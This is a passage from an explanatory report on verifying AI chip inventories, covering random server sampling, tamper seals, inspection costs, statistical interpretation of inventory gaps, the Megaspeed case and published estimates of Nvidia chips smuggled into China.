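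The owner must not be able to predict or influence which servers are chosen for inspection. The inspectors should draw the sample after the freeze and go to the chosen servers immediately. If the two sides distrust each other, each can supply half of the random number that determines the draw. If a chosen server is missing, the inspectors should record it as missing and not accept a substitute.

If 295 tests find nothing wrong, the inspectors can say that they would probably have noticed 125 or more false servers, but not that there are none. The tests also can't detect servers that the owner left off the list, because a sample drawn from the declaration only checks the servers declared there. Inspectors can find undeclared servers at the sites they visit by picking machines in the room and looking for them on the list, as in a registry audit, but this won't reveal servers in a building they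 don't know about.

### Seals, cameras and exits

After checking a server, inspectors can put a numbered, tamper-evident tag on its case and record the tag's number with the server's serial number. If the tag is still intact at a later visit, nobody has opened the lid to take out a board since the check. The inspectors will also recognise the server if it turns up at another site.

Sealing whole racks takes less work. If each rack holds four servers, the company has 3,125 racks and would need 6,250 seals, one for the front door and one for the back door of each rack. Baker reports that the IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year worldwide in 2019 and 2020, which is about as many as four companies of this size would need. The gaps for cables and cooling pipes would have to be too small for a board to pass through.

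Technicians will still need to open racks for repairs. A large site may need several repairs a day, so sending them all to one room with a camera is probably more practical than having an inspector present for each one. In that room, a technician records the old and new boards and puts the old one in a locked cage. Inspectors then compare the repair log with the broken seals and the boards in the cage. If a broken seal has no matching entry, the server needs another test.

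Scher and Thiergart would point the cameras at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies them. They expect inspectors would probably install their own cameras, although they could share the owner's. The Supermicro case illustrates why it matters who controls the footage. Surveillance cameras recorded the alleged work with the hair dryer, but the recording could have helped the Commerce Department's officer only if someone had shown it to the officer before the inspection.

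Guards at the exits have to look for single boards as well as whole servers, because an H100 board fits in a backpack or a waste bin. Scher and Thiergart think data centers' existing fences and cameras are probably good enough, provided both sides can monitor them. An inspector from the other side would also have to watch the guards, since the owner employs them. These measures can end when the custodian removes the chips or replaces the owner's staff with its own, but they would have to continue for years under an agreement that leaves the chips with their owners.

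### Time, cost and trade secrets

The three proposals differ mainly in how much access they ask for. Scher and Thiergart see physical access as a substitute for technology that isn't ready. In late 2024 they estimated how long each method would take to prepare:

| Method | Preparation time | Main burden on the owner | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking identifiers | Under 1 year | Visits to server rooms | Site layout, chip models and numbers |
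| Monitoring exits | Under 2 years | Searches of staff and deliveries | Movements of people and equipment |
| Tamper-evident seals and packaging | 1–5 years | Slower repairs | Very little |
| Locating chips by signal timing | 2–4 years | Changes to software or hardware | Only a chip's approximate location |

The last method needs the least access, but it relies on the chips' secret keys. If a handover happened soon, the custodian would have to depend on people inspecting buildings in person. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may resist this. They suggest first moving chips into fewer data centers, so that there are fewer buildings to inspect. In a handover, however, moving chips before the first count would give the owner a chance to divert some on the way.

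Wasil and colleagues describe a broader inspection, which also covers the chips' activity logs, the code they run and records of large training runs. Inspectors would need this information to enforce limits on AI training, but not to count chips. Inspectors can stay at a site permanently or arrive on short notice when they suspect a violation. Permanent inspectors are better at preventing chips from leaving, while short-notice visits give the owner less time to prepare replicas. Wasil and colleagues cite New START as a precedent for a more limited arrangement. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, with fixed rules about what inspectors could count. Data center owners would probably accept a fixed list of checks more readily than general access.

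Baker is the only one of the three to estimate costs in any detail. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, and fewer still contained advanced AI chips. The number of visits looks manageable, although the AI building boom has made the data center estimates out of date. The length of each visit may be a bigger problem. A full inventory at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks. If ten inspectors worked in pairs and each pair needed half an hour per server, they would finish 295 tests in about four working days, but 2,760 would take about seven weeks.

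Baker assumes, pessimistically, that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. If testing one server also idled 100 chips for a day, 295 tests would use up 29,500 chip-days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $1.4 million. The larger sample would cost about $13 million, or roughly 0.4% of the purchase price of 100,000 H100s, which is affordable for a one-off handover. The cost could be higher during a large training run, because stopping a few servers can interrupt the whole run. The owner could reduce the loss by scheduling the tests between runs.

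Trade secrets are easier to protect in a count than in most other inspections. The owner can save its work, clear the chips' memory and disconnect its storage before the inspectors start a server from their own drive. The owner may fear that the drive contains spyware, so the inspectors can bring several identical drives and let the owner choose one to keep and examine. The inspectors can leave the used drives behind and take only the serial numbers and test results. They would still see how the owner arranges and cools its clusters, which some companies regard as a secret. A cloud company may also not want them to know which customers use which racks. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting access to what the inspectors need, so covering cooling equipment and customers' names should be acceptable as long as every chip remains visible.

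In a full handover, the owner is about to lose the machines, so it can copy its models elsewhere, erase the drives and let inspectors shut down whole rooms at a time. The inspectors could then test far more than 295 servers without interrupting anyone's work. The owner would therefore have few good reasons to insist on label checks alone.

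## When does a gap in the count point to hidden chips?

Once inspectors have counted the chips, they compare the total with the number in the records. Suppose a cloud company held 400,000 chips a year ago. Since then it has received 150,000, shipped 30,000 to other owners and scrapped 12,000 with proper documents. The book inventory is:

400,000 + 150,000 − 30,000 − 12,000 = 508,000

Inspectors count 499,000 chips against a book inventory of 508,000, so the gap is 9,000, or about 1.8% of the book inventory. The company may have hidden the missing chips, or its records may be wrong. If the missing chips are H100s, they cost around $280 million at 2025 prices, so an honest company would want to find them too.

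### Innocent causes

Several ordinary events could produce much or all of this gap. The sizes below are illustrations for this company, not measured averages.

| Cause | How it creates a gap | Possible size | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded scrap | A technician throws away a dead chip without logging it | 4,000 chips | Repair logs, recyclers' receipts |
| Warranty returns | The company records the replacement but not the faulty chip it sent back | 1,800 chips, if 2% go back and clerks miss a fifth of them | Manufacturer's returns records |
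| Resale | One office sells 200 old servers without telling another | 1,600 chips | Buyer's invoice, then the buyer's racks |
| Goods in transit | The books include chips that are still on their way | 8,650 chips, if delivery takes three weeks | Shipping papers |
| Duplicate records | A clerk enters a delivery of 1,000 servers twice | 8,000 chips | Repeated serial numbers |
| Different units | The receiving office counts 9,000 two-die packages as 18,000 chips | 9,000 chips | Model numbers |

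The scrap figure is the hardest to estimate because companies rarely publish how many chips they retire. One of the best public sources is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes a 54-day stretch of training on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of the 220 faults affected a different chip, 1.3% of the chips had a fault in 54 days, or about 9% a year. Restarting a machine often clears such a fault, so Meta probably had to replace a much smaller share of its chips. At 9% a year, a company with about 450,000 chips would have around 41,000 faults a year. If one fault in ten ended with a chip leaving the building unrecorded, about 4,000 chips would be missing from the count.

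Timing errors can be just as large and are easier to resolve. The company receives 150,000 chips a year, or nearly 2,900 a week, so three weeks' deliveries almost equal the gap. Epoch AI also corrects for timing when it compares chip sales with the supply of components, allowing for manufacturing delays and for chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet booked as revenue.

Inspectors can also use serial numbers to look for a pattern in the missing chips. Failed chips should be scattered across many racks and months. If the missing chips filled 1,125 complete servers from one delivery, failure would be an unlikely explanation. The delivery might be late, or someone might have diverted it, and the shipping company's records could help show which.

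### From a gap to a probability

Suppose audits of similar honest companies have found that undocumented losses average 5,000 chips a year, with a standard deviation of 2,000. The gap of 9,000 is then two standard deviations above the average:

(9,000 − 5,000) / 2,000 = 2

If the losses follow a normal distribution, an honest company would have a gap at least this large about 2.3% of the time. Inspectors who accept a 5% risk of a false alarm would set their threshold at about 8,300 chips and investigate this gap. At a 1% risk, the threshold would be about 9,650 chips, and they would not investigate.

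The 2.3% figure is the chance of such a gap if the company is honest, so it doesn't mean the company is 97.7% likely to be hiding chips. To work out how likely the company is to be honest given the gap, inspectors also need to know how suspicious they were beforehand and how likely a dishonest company would be to have this gap.

Bayes' rule combines these. Suppose inspectors thought there was a 10% chance of concealment before the count, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that this gap is five times likelier if the company is hiding chips than if it isn't. They multiply the odds by five:

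1/9 × 5 = 5/9

5 / (5 + 9) ≈ 36%

Concealment is now a serious possibility, but an innocent explanation is still more likely. If the inspectors had initially put the probability of concealment at 1%, they would now put it at about 5%. If they had started at 50%, they would now be at 83%. Two governments that trusted the company to different degrees beforehand could therefore accept the same count and still disagree about how likely it is that the company hid chips.

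The factor of five also depends on an assumption about how many chips a dishonest company would be likely to hide. If every number up to 6,000 is equally likely, the normal distribution gives a factor of about five. If every number up to 40,000 is equally likely, the factor falls to about 0.9, so the gap slightly lowers the suspicion, because most amounts in that range would have left a gap far larger than 9,000. Inspectors should agree on these assumptions before the count, or they may choose whichever ones support what they already believe.

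Later evidence can move the estimate further. If the company refuses to release its repair logs, and a company hiding chips is three times as likely to refuse as one that isn't, the probability of hidden chips rises from 36% to about 63%. This step assumes the gap and the refusal are independent evidence. If poor record-keeping caused both, multiplying the factors overstates the probability.

Inspectors also have to avoid counting the same losses twice. Suppose the 5,000 expected losses include 3,000 warranty returns that a typical company forgets to record. The manufacturer then confirms exactly 3,000 unrecorded returns from this company. The gap shrinks from 9,000 to 6,000, but inspectors should now expect only 2,000 other losses, so the excess is still 4,000. Returns would have explained the excess only if there had been far more than 3,000 of them.

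### Why a zero gap proves little

Suppose the company also bought 20,000 chips through a shell company and keeps them in a rented warehouse. Like uranium in a secret plant, these chips appear in neither the records nor the count, so they don't change the gap.

A zero gap is therefore about equally likely whether or not this second stock exists. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to one, so a 10% suspicion stays at about 10%. A zero gap is still useful evidence against cruder cheating, in which the owner removes chips already recorded in the inventory.

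A perfect match would be a little strange for this company, because a gap of zero is 2.5 standard deviations below its usual loss of 5,000 chips. The company might keep unusually good records, or it might have edited its books to match the racks. Inspectors can tell which by comparing its receipts with the suppliers' copies.

### Megaspeed: 50,000 chips that nobody has publicly located

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, has a much larger gap than the one in the example. According to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia cataloged Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. Ordinary failures or clerical mistakes can't plausibly explain a difference of at least 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

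Epoch AI's analysts assume that about 80% of the missing chips are Blackwells, a newer and faster generation than the H100, and convert the gap into about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They are uncertain how many of these chips were diverted, and their range starts at zero.

The two numbers in the subtraction also come from different kinds of records. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), the news site Cryptopolitan's summary of the Bloomberg report, attributes the import figure to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. The other figure is the seller's own list of the chips it saw, not an independent inventory of every place where Megaspeed might keep chips.

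The figures for individual models are hard to reconcile. More than half of the imports were reportedly Blackwells, or at least 68,000 chips, yet Nvidia's staff reportedly saw only a few thousand of them in Megaspeed's data centers. If both statements refer to numbers of chips, more than 60,000 Blackwells were somewhere else. That is more than the whole gap, so Nvidia would also have cataloged more older chips than Megaspeed imported. Perhaps "more than half" refers to value, or the visits took place at different times. A count by model and date, rather than a single total, would settle this.

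Nvidia and Megaspeed both deny any diversion, and Megaspeed said it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls. In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*) that the company had visited Megaspeed several times, found no evidence of diversion and seen "a small commercial cloud", an odd description of a firm with billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia later said that it had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. Cryptopolitan reports that an Nvidia official declined to say whether the chips in storage made up the difference. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said the chips were where they were supposed to be, but a month later it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them. Even if that meant 99%, about 1,360 chips would still be unidentified.

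Storage could reasonably explain at least part of the gap. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a new US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. A company rushing to beat that deadline could easily have bought more chips than it had room to install. But a smuggler would have had the same reason to hurry, so the timing doesn't favour either explanation.

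Inspectors should also be cautious about Nvidia's assurances. A joint statement by the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says that in May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. Nvidia's public reassurances came after that. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators questioned Jensen Huang about an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. None of this proves that Nvidia miscounted, but a seller under investigation has reasons to want its customer's chips to be all accounted for.

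The investigations have not established where the chips are. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed.

Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said the police found no GPUs, only racks that seemed never to have been unpacked. The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, "possibly by private jet". Private jets seem unlikely to have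 been the main route. An eight-chip server weighs 130 kg, so servers holding 50,000 chips would weigh about 800 tonnes and need hundreds of flights. Smugglers could have reduced the weight by removing the boards, or sent most of the servers by sea.

In November 2026 the two US departments confirmed a criminal investigation was under way. Commerce then added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say diversion occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia has also opened an investigation into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware it had imported.

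The strongest public evidence is a single rack. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte as the source of one GB300 rack at a site linked to Alice Huang. The site is in Shanghai, and Gigabyte is investigating, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The rack makes it more likely that some restricted hardware reached people connected with Megaspeed. But this type of rack holds 72 chips, about 0.14% of the gap, and investigators would still need to show that Megaspeed had bought it. A serial number that matched one of Megaspeed's import records would be much stronger evidence. On 3 December, Jensen Huang told senators that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had complied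 with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to make a comprehensive inventory of its GPUs, according to Cheong's *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (2026). The inventory could close much of the gap if the firm lists serial numbers, tests a random sample and lets investigators compare the list with suppliers' records. The inventory would be more convincing if the firm worked for the investigators. For now, 50,000 is best understood as the number of chips nobody has publicly located, not the number smuggled.

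### How many missing chips would matter?

Inspectors can't investigate every missing chip with the same urgency, so they need a threshold like the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards. One way to set it is to work out how many chips could complete a forbidden training run before anyone noticed.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose that 1,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other:

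1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^17 operations per second

10^24 / (3.96 × 10^17) ≈ 2.53 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A thousand H100s is therefore a reasonable significant quantity if inspectors would discover the loss within a month. If discovery took longer, fewer chips could finish the run. About 325 H100s could finish it in 90 days, the longest that Scher and colleagues would let parties go between updates to their chip registers, and about 80 could finish it in a year. A party that used 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed would need only about 12 days with 1,000 H100s, so the parties would also have to agree on what precision and speed to assume.

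The choice of training limit matters even more. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount as algorithms improve. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s could complete in about four months. They would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 operations, which the same chips could complete in seven hours. But if the parties worried only about runs above 10^26 operations, they would need to detect the loss of about 100,000 H100s rather than 1,000, since it would take that many to perform 10^26 operations in a month.

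With the lower figure, ordinary errors in the records are far larger than one significant quantity. In a stock of 5 million H100-equivalents, a 1% error is 50,000, or 50 significant quantities. Outside estimates are even less precise. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s in the second quarter of 2023 at 150,868, with a range from 127,870 to 179,142. That range is about 51 significant quantities wide for one product line in one quarter.

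The cloud company in the example has better records, but they still aren't good enough to reliably detect a loss of 1,000 chips. With a standard deviation of 2,000 chips and a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 6,600 chips. To have the same chance of detecting a loss of 1,000, they would need to reduce the standard deviation to about 300, or 0.06% of the book inventory.

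To do that, they would have to trace individual chips until they had explained nearly every missing serial number, since refining the averages probably wouldn't be enough. The company can realistically do this for recent purchases but perhaps not for older ones. The parties may also prefer to set a larger significant quantity for old stock, as long as they admit that a smaller hidden cluster could then escape notice.

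### When the inventory is merely late

An inventory can also be incomplete because nobody has finished it. The United States keeps serial-number records of certain sensitive weapons it sends abroad, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles, and its officials are supposed to inventory the weapons after delivery. The Pentagon inspector general's January 2024 report, *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine*, found that in June 2023 inventories were overdue for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion worth of these weapons in Ukraine, or 59% by value.

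The inspector general blamed the backlog on staff shortages, limits on travel in a war zone and poor checks on the data, and found that it had shrunk since the full-scale invasion began. The evaluation did not cover whether anyone had diverted the weapons. The 59% was the share that officials had not checked on time, and it didn't mean that any of those weapons had gone missing.

The backlog was weak evidence of diversion, because inspectors who can't reach the front line will miss their deadlines whether or not anyone is stealing missiles. The same delay would be more suspicious at a data center in peacetime, where an honest owner could let inspectors in. A backlog is dangerous in either case, because it gives a thief more time to act before anyone notices.

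A chip custodian should report three numbers for each site: chips that inspectors have found, chips they looked for and couldn't find, and chips they haven't checked yet. If Megaspeed's 50,000 chips were reported this way, the public would know whether they were missing from a warehouse or hadn't been counted.

### What to do about a gap

Before accusing the cloud company of hiding its 9,000 missing chips, inspectors should send it the list of missing serial numbers and ask it to explain each one. They should send the same list to the suppliers and repair firms at the same time, so that the company can't agree on a story with them first. Chip movements at the company's sites should remain frozen in the meantime. The replies would reveal many of the causes in the table, including late deliveries and double entries.

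If thousands of chips are still missing, a different team should recount the affected sites, including storerooms and repair workshops. The team should also check whether any of the missing serial numbers have appeared at another site. The recount may correct a mistake by the first inspectors, which is another reason to keep the first result confidential until the recount is finished.

When a recount doesn't resolve the gap, inspectors need the right to visit undeclared warehouses, read resellers' books and interview staff in private. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections among their methods for locating chips. The agreement should set out these rights in advance, since North Korea refused such access when it mattered most. The custodian could also stop new deliveries at this stage. Commerce's listing of Megaspeed is a precedent for acting on a risk of diversion without first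 proving it.

A finding of noncompliance should require more than an unexplained gap in the count. Good grounds would include forged records, a missing chip found running in an undeclared building, or a refusal of access that the agreement guarantees. If the company has cooperated but its old records are too poor, the custodian should report that it can't verify the inventory. Iraq's unexplained gaps show why an unverified inventory shouldn't be treated as proof of a hidden stock. The custodian can still require closer monitoring, because an honest company with poor records may have lost chips to a dishonest employee.

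The custodian has to take these steps quickly. If all 9,000 missing chips were H100s in one hidden cluster, they could perform 10^24 operations in a little over three days. In the Megaspeed case, 17 months passed between the on-site check in June 2025 and the Entity List decision. For a gap this large, a custodian should set deadlines in days, and start recounting and seeking wider access while the company is still answering the query. For a gap of 20 chips, it could reasonably wait for the answer.

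## What can trade data, court cases and market reporting reveal about diverted chips?

A recount can show that chips are missing from a company's sites, but not where they went. Investigators can sometimes trace them through customs records, company registers, loan documents, resale offers and court cases. These sources may also reveal chips that the declaring party never recorded. Most of the public evidence concerns Nvidia chips smuggled into China, because the United States has restricted sales of the best ones there since 2022.

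### Following chips through public records

Some countries release a record of each shipment that crosses their border, with the sender, recipient, goods and value. Commercial databases sell access to these records. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used such data to trace six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. In two of them, a firm called Etron Vietnam sent 24 A100s to a company in Hong Kong. The customs data showed the route but not the Chinese connection, which the investigators learned of from a trade association that linked Etron Vietnam to a Chinese company's website.

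In *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers. It described three ways that restricted chips probably reach Chinese users:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
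- Traders sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.
- Importers with opaque ownership bought chips in bulk. The main example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would have held only about 440 chips. C4ADS thinks its totals almost certainly understate the flow because it counted only chips named in the documents. Smugglers have labelled shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A search for "A100" won't find those shipments. Trade data is therefore better for learning how chips travel than for counting them.

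Chinese buyers have been surprisingly open about which chips they want. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Buyers named Nvidia products in many of the notices, which they published through official military channels. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a contract for four A100s that a state telecommunications institute awarded to a supplier that wasn't an authorised Nvidia distributor. It also lists a maritime university's tender for two A800s, for which the university had not yet awarded a contract. A tender is evidence of demand for chips, but it doesn't establish that any were delivered.

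Loan documents can be more precise, because lenders may record serial numbers when Chinese companies borrow against their servers. The New York Times reviewed hundreds of pages of such filings with China's central bank and compared the serial numbers with records on the websites of two server makers, Supermicro and Gigabyte. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), the Straits Times' reprint of the investigation, reports nearly 400 servers at companies with ties to the former Megaspeed executive and her family. Most held H100s or H200s, and 28 held Blackwells. At eight chips a server, the total is about 3,200 chips. The filings never mentioned Nvidia, so a search for the company's name would have missed them all.

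Bloomberg found the Shanghai GB300 rack in the same way. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a company had offered it as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Jensen Huang had claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle, since one rack can weigh more than 1,500 kg. A filing links a serial number to an owner, so inspectors can look for that server. It doesn't quite prove that the server exists, because a borrower could invent collateral to get a loan.

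### Court cases and hidden trackers

Prosecutors can obtain private messages, bank records and testimony that outside researchers can't. On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case. They allege that he used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026), and that he financed purchases for Megaspeed (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Shao is a fugitive, so a court may not test these claims soon.

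If the allegations are true, an inspector who searched the sellers' books for Megaspeed's name would have missed these orders. Prosecutions also tend to come late, as they did in the Supermicro case.

A tracking device can reveal a diversion while it is happening. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* summarises a Reuters report that American agencies have hidden trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, some in the packaging and some inside the machines. BIS reportedly oversees the work. In some cases the agencies had a court order or a company's help, and in others the companies reportedly didn't know. The US government hasn't confirmed any of this, but smugglers seem to believe it. Chinese resellers reportedly check for trackers, and court papers in one case describe a conspirator telling an accomplice to look for them.

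Agencies put trackers in shipments they already suspect, so the results can't show what share of all shipments smugglers divert. An agency could estimate that share by hiding trackers in randomly chosen shipments. If it tracked 500 shipments and 15 reached China, the estimate would be about 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 5%. The true rate would be somewhat higher if smugglers found and removed some of the trackers.

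### Estimating the total from known diversions

Researchers have no random sample of diversions, so they extrapolate from the cases that came to light. Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most detailed attempt. It starts with a database of 12 alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed's unlocated chips (111,000) make up 89% of the total in H100-equivalents.

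Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that may be false or exaggerated. It assumes that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also applies a general discount, assuming that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate.

Finally, it divides by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. A simplified version of the calculation uses the midpoint of each range:

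(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

If investigators detect 25% of smuggling, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the total is:

153,000 / 0.25 ≈ 612,000

Epoch AI's full simulation varies all the inputs at once and gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can account for nearly all of that range. In the simplified version, a detection rate of 80% gives 191,000 and a rate of 10% gives 1.53 million.

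Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its figure partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that detection should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is plausible, but chip investigators have no equivalent of the random audits that tax authorities can use to learn how much evasion they normally miss. Epoch AI also gives a range of 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. Feldgoise, in the interview with Tavenner, compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% is under water. The true total is twice the known amount in the first case and ten times in the second.

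In April, Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed and the front company in the Supermicro case were separate businesses with different suppliers. Prosecutors alleged in the December indictment that the Supermicro scheme also served Megaspeed, so Epoch AI's database may count some servers twice. In the extreme case, where the Supermicro figure already includes all of Megaspeed's missing chips, the database's total would fall to 171,000 H100-equivalents. But the indictment also makes it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, which would raise the estimate.

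### Estimating it again from the resale market

Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so vendors advertise them and talk to journalists. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors selling them, and The New York Times counted nearly 100 stores. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The Financial Times later reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China between April and July 2025, and that one seller sold almost $400 million worth.

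Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells in a year. It then allows for buyers who arrange their own imports and never use a vendor. Suppose 75 vendors sell 1,600 chips each, and 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors:

75 × 1,600 / 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips a year

All three values lie within Epoch AI's ranges, but those ranges are very wide. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Over both years, the resale model's median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

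CNAS researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS warns that this figure is probably unreliable, and several vendors could easily have been advertising the same chips.

### Do the two estimates reconcile?

Every chip smuggled into China has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a Chinese user, so the diversion and resale estimates should match. They differ by about 170,000 H100-equivalents, which is small compared with either estimate's range.

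The agreement between Epoch AI's two estimates is less reassuring than it looks. Both come from models with many assumptions, whereas nuclear inspectors compare measurements. The ranges are so wide that they would still overlap if one median were twice the other. The estimates also share some evidence, since five cases appear in both datasets and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on the market may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

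Epoch AI combines the estimates by averaging random draws from both, with more weight on the diversion estimate. This gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is higher than that of either estimate alone because the two draws are rarely both very low. That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are mostly independent, which is doubtful when both rely on some of the same reporting. The interval also leaves about a 5% chance that the true total is below 290,000, although Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000.

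Other researchers have produced somewhat lower figures. CNAS simulated smuggling in 2024 through two kinds of buyer: small shell companies, and real cloud providers that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians and 90% intervals:

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
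|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

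The estimates are closer when counted in chips than in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer models. It thinks that about half of the smuggled chips in 2025 were Blackwells. The three studies also aren't independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

Investigators could use serial numbers to measure the share of smuggled chips they detect, instead of guessing it. Suppose they have the serial numbers of 100,000 chips that they know smugglers took to China. Inspectors later find 20,000 smuggled chips there, and 5,000 of them are on the list. Since a quarter of the chips found were on the list, investigators had apparently detected a quarter of all the smuggled chips, so the total is about 400,000. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish and checking what share of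 a later catch is marked. The method assumes that chips on the list are as likely to turn up as any others, but owners who knew about the list would try to hide those chips first. A handover would be the best opportunity to try the method, because inspectors would be reading serial numbers anyway.

### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

None of these estimates covers chips that stay outside China while Chinese companies use them over the internet. In September 2026, The New York Times investigated a large supplier of such chips, the Californian server maker Aivres. According to Asia Times's account of the investigation, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips. Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers.

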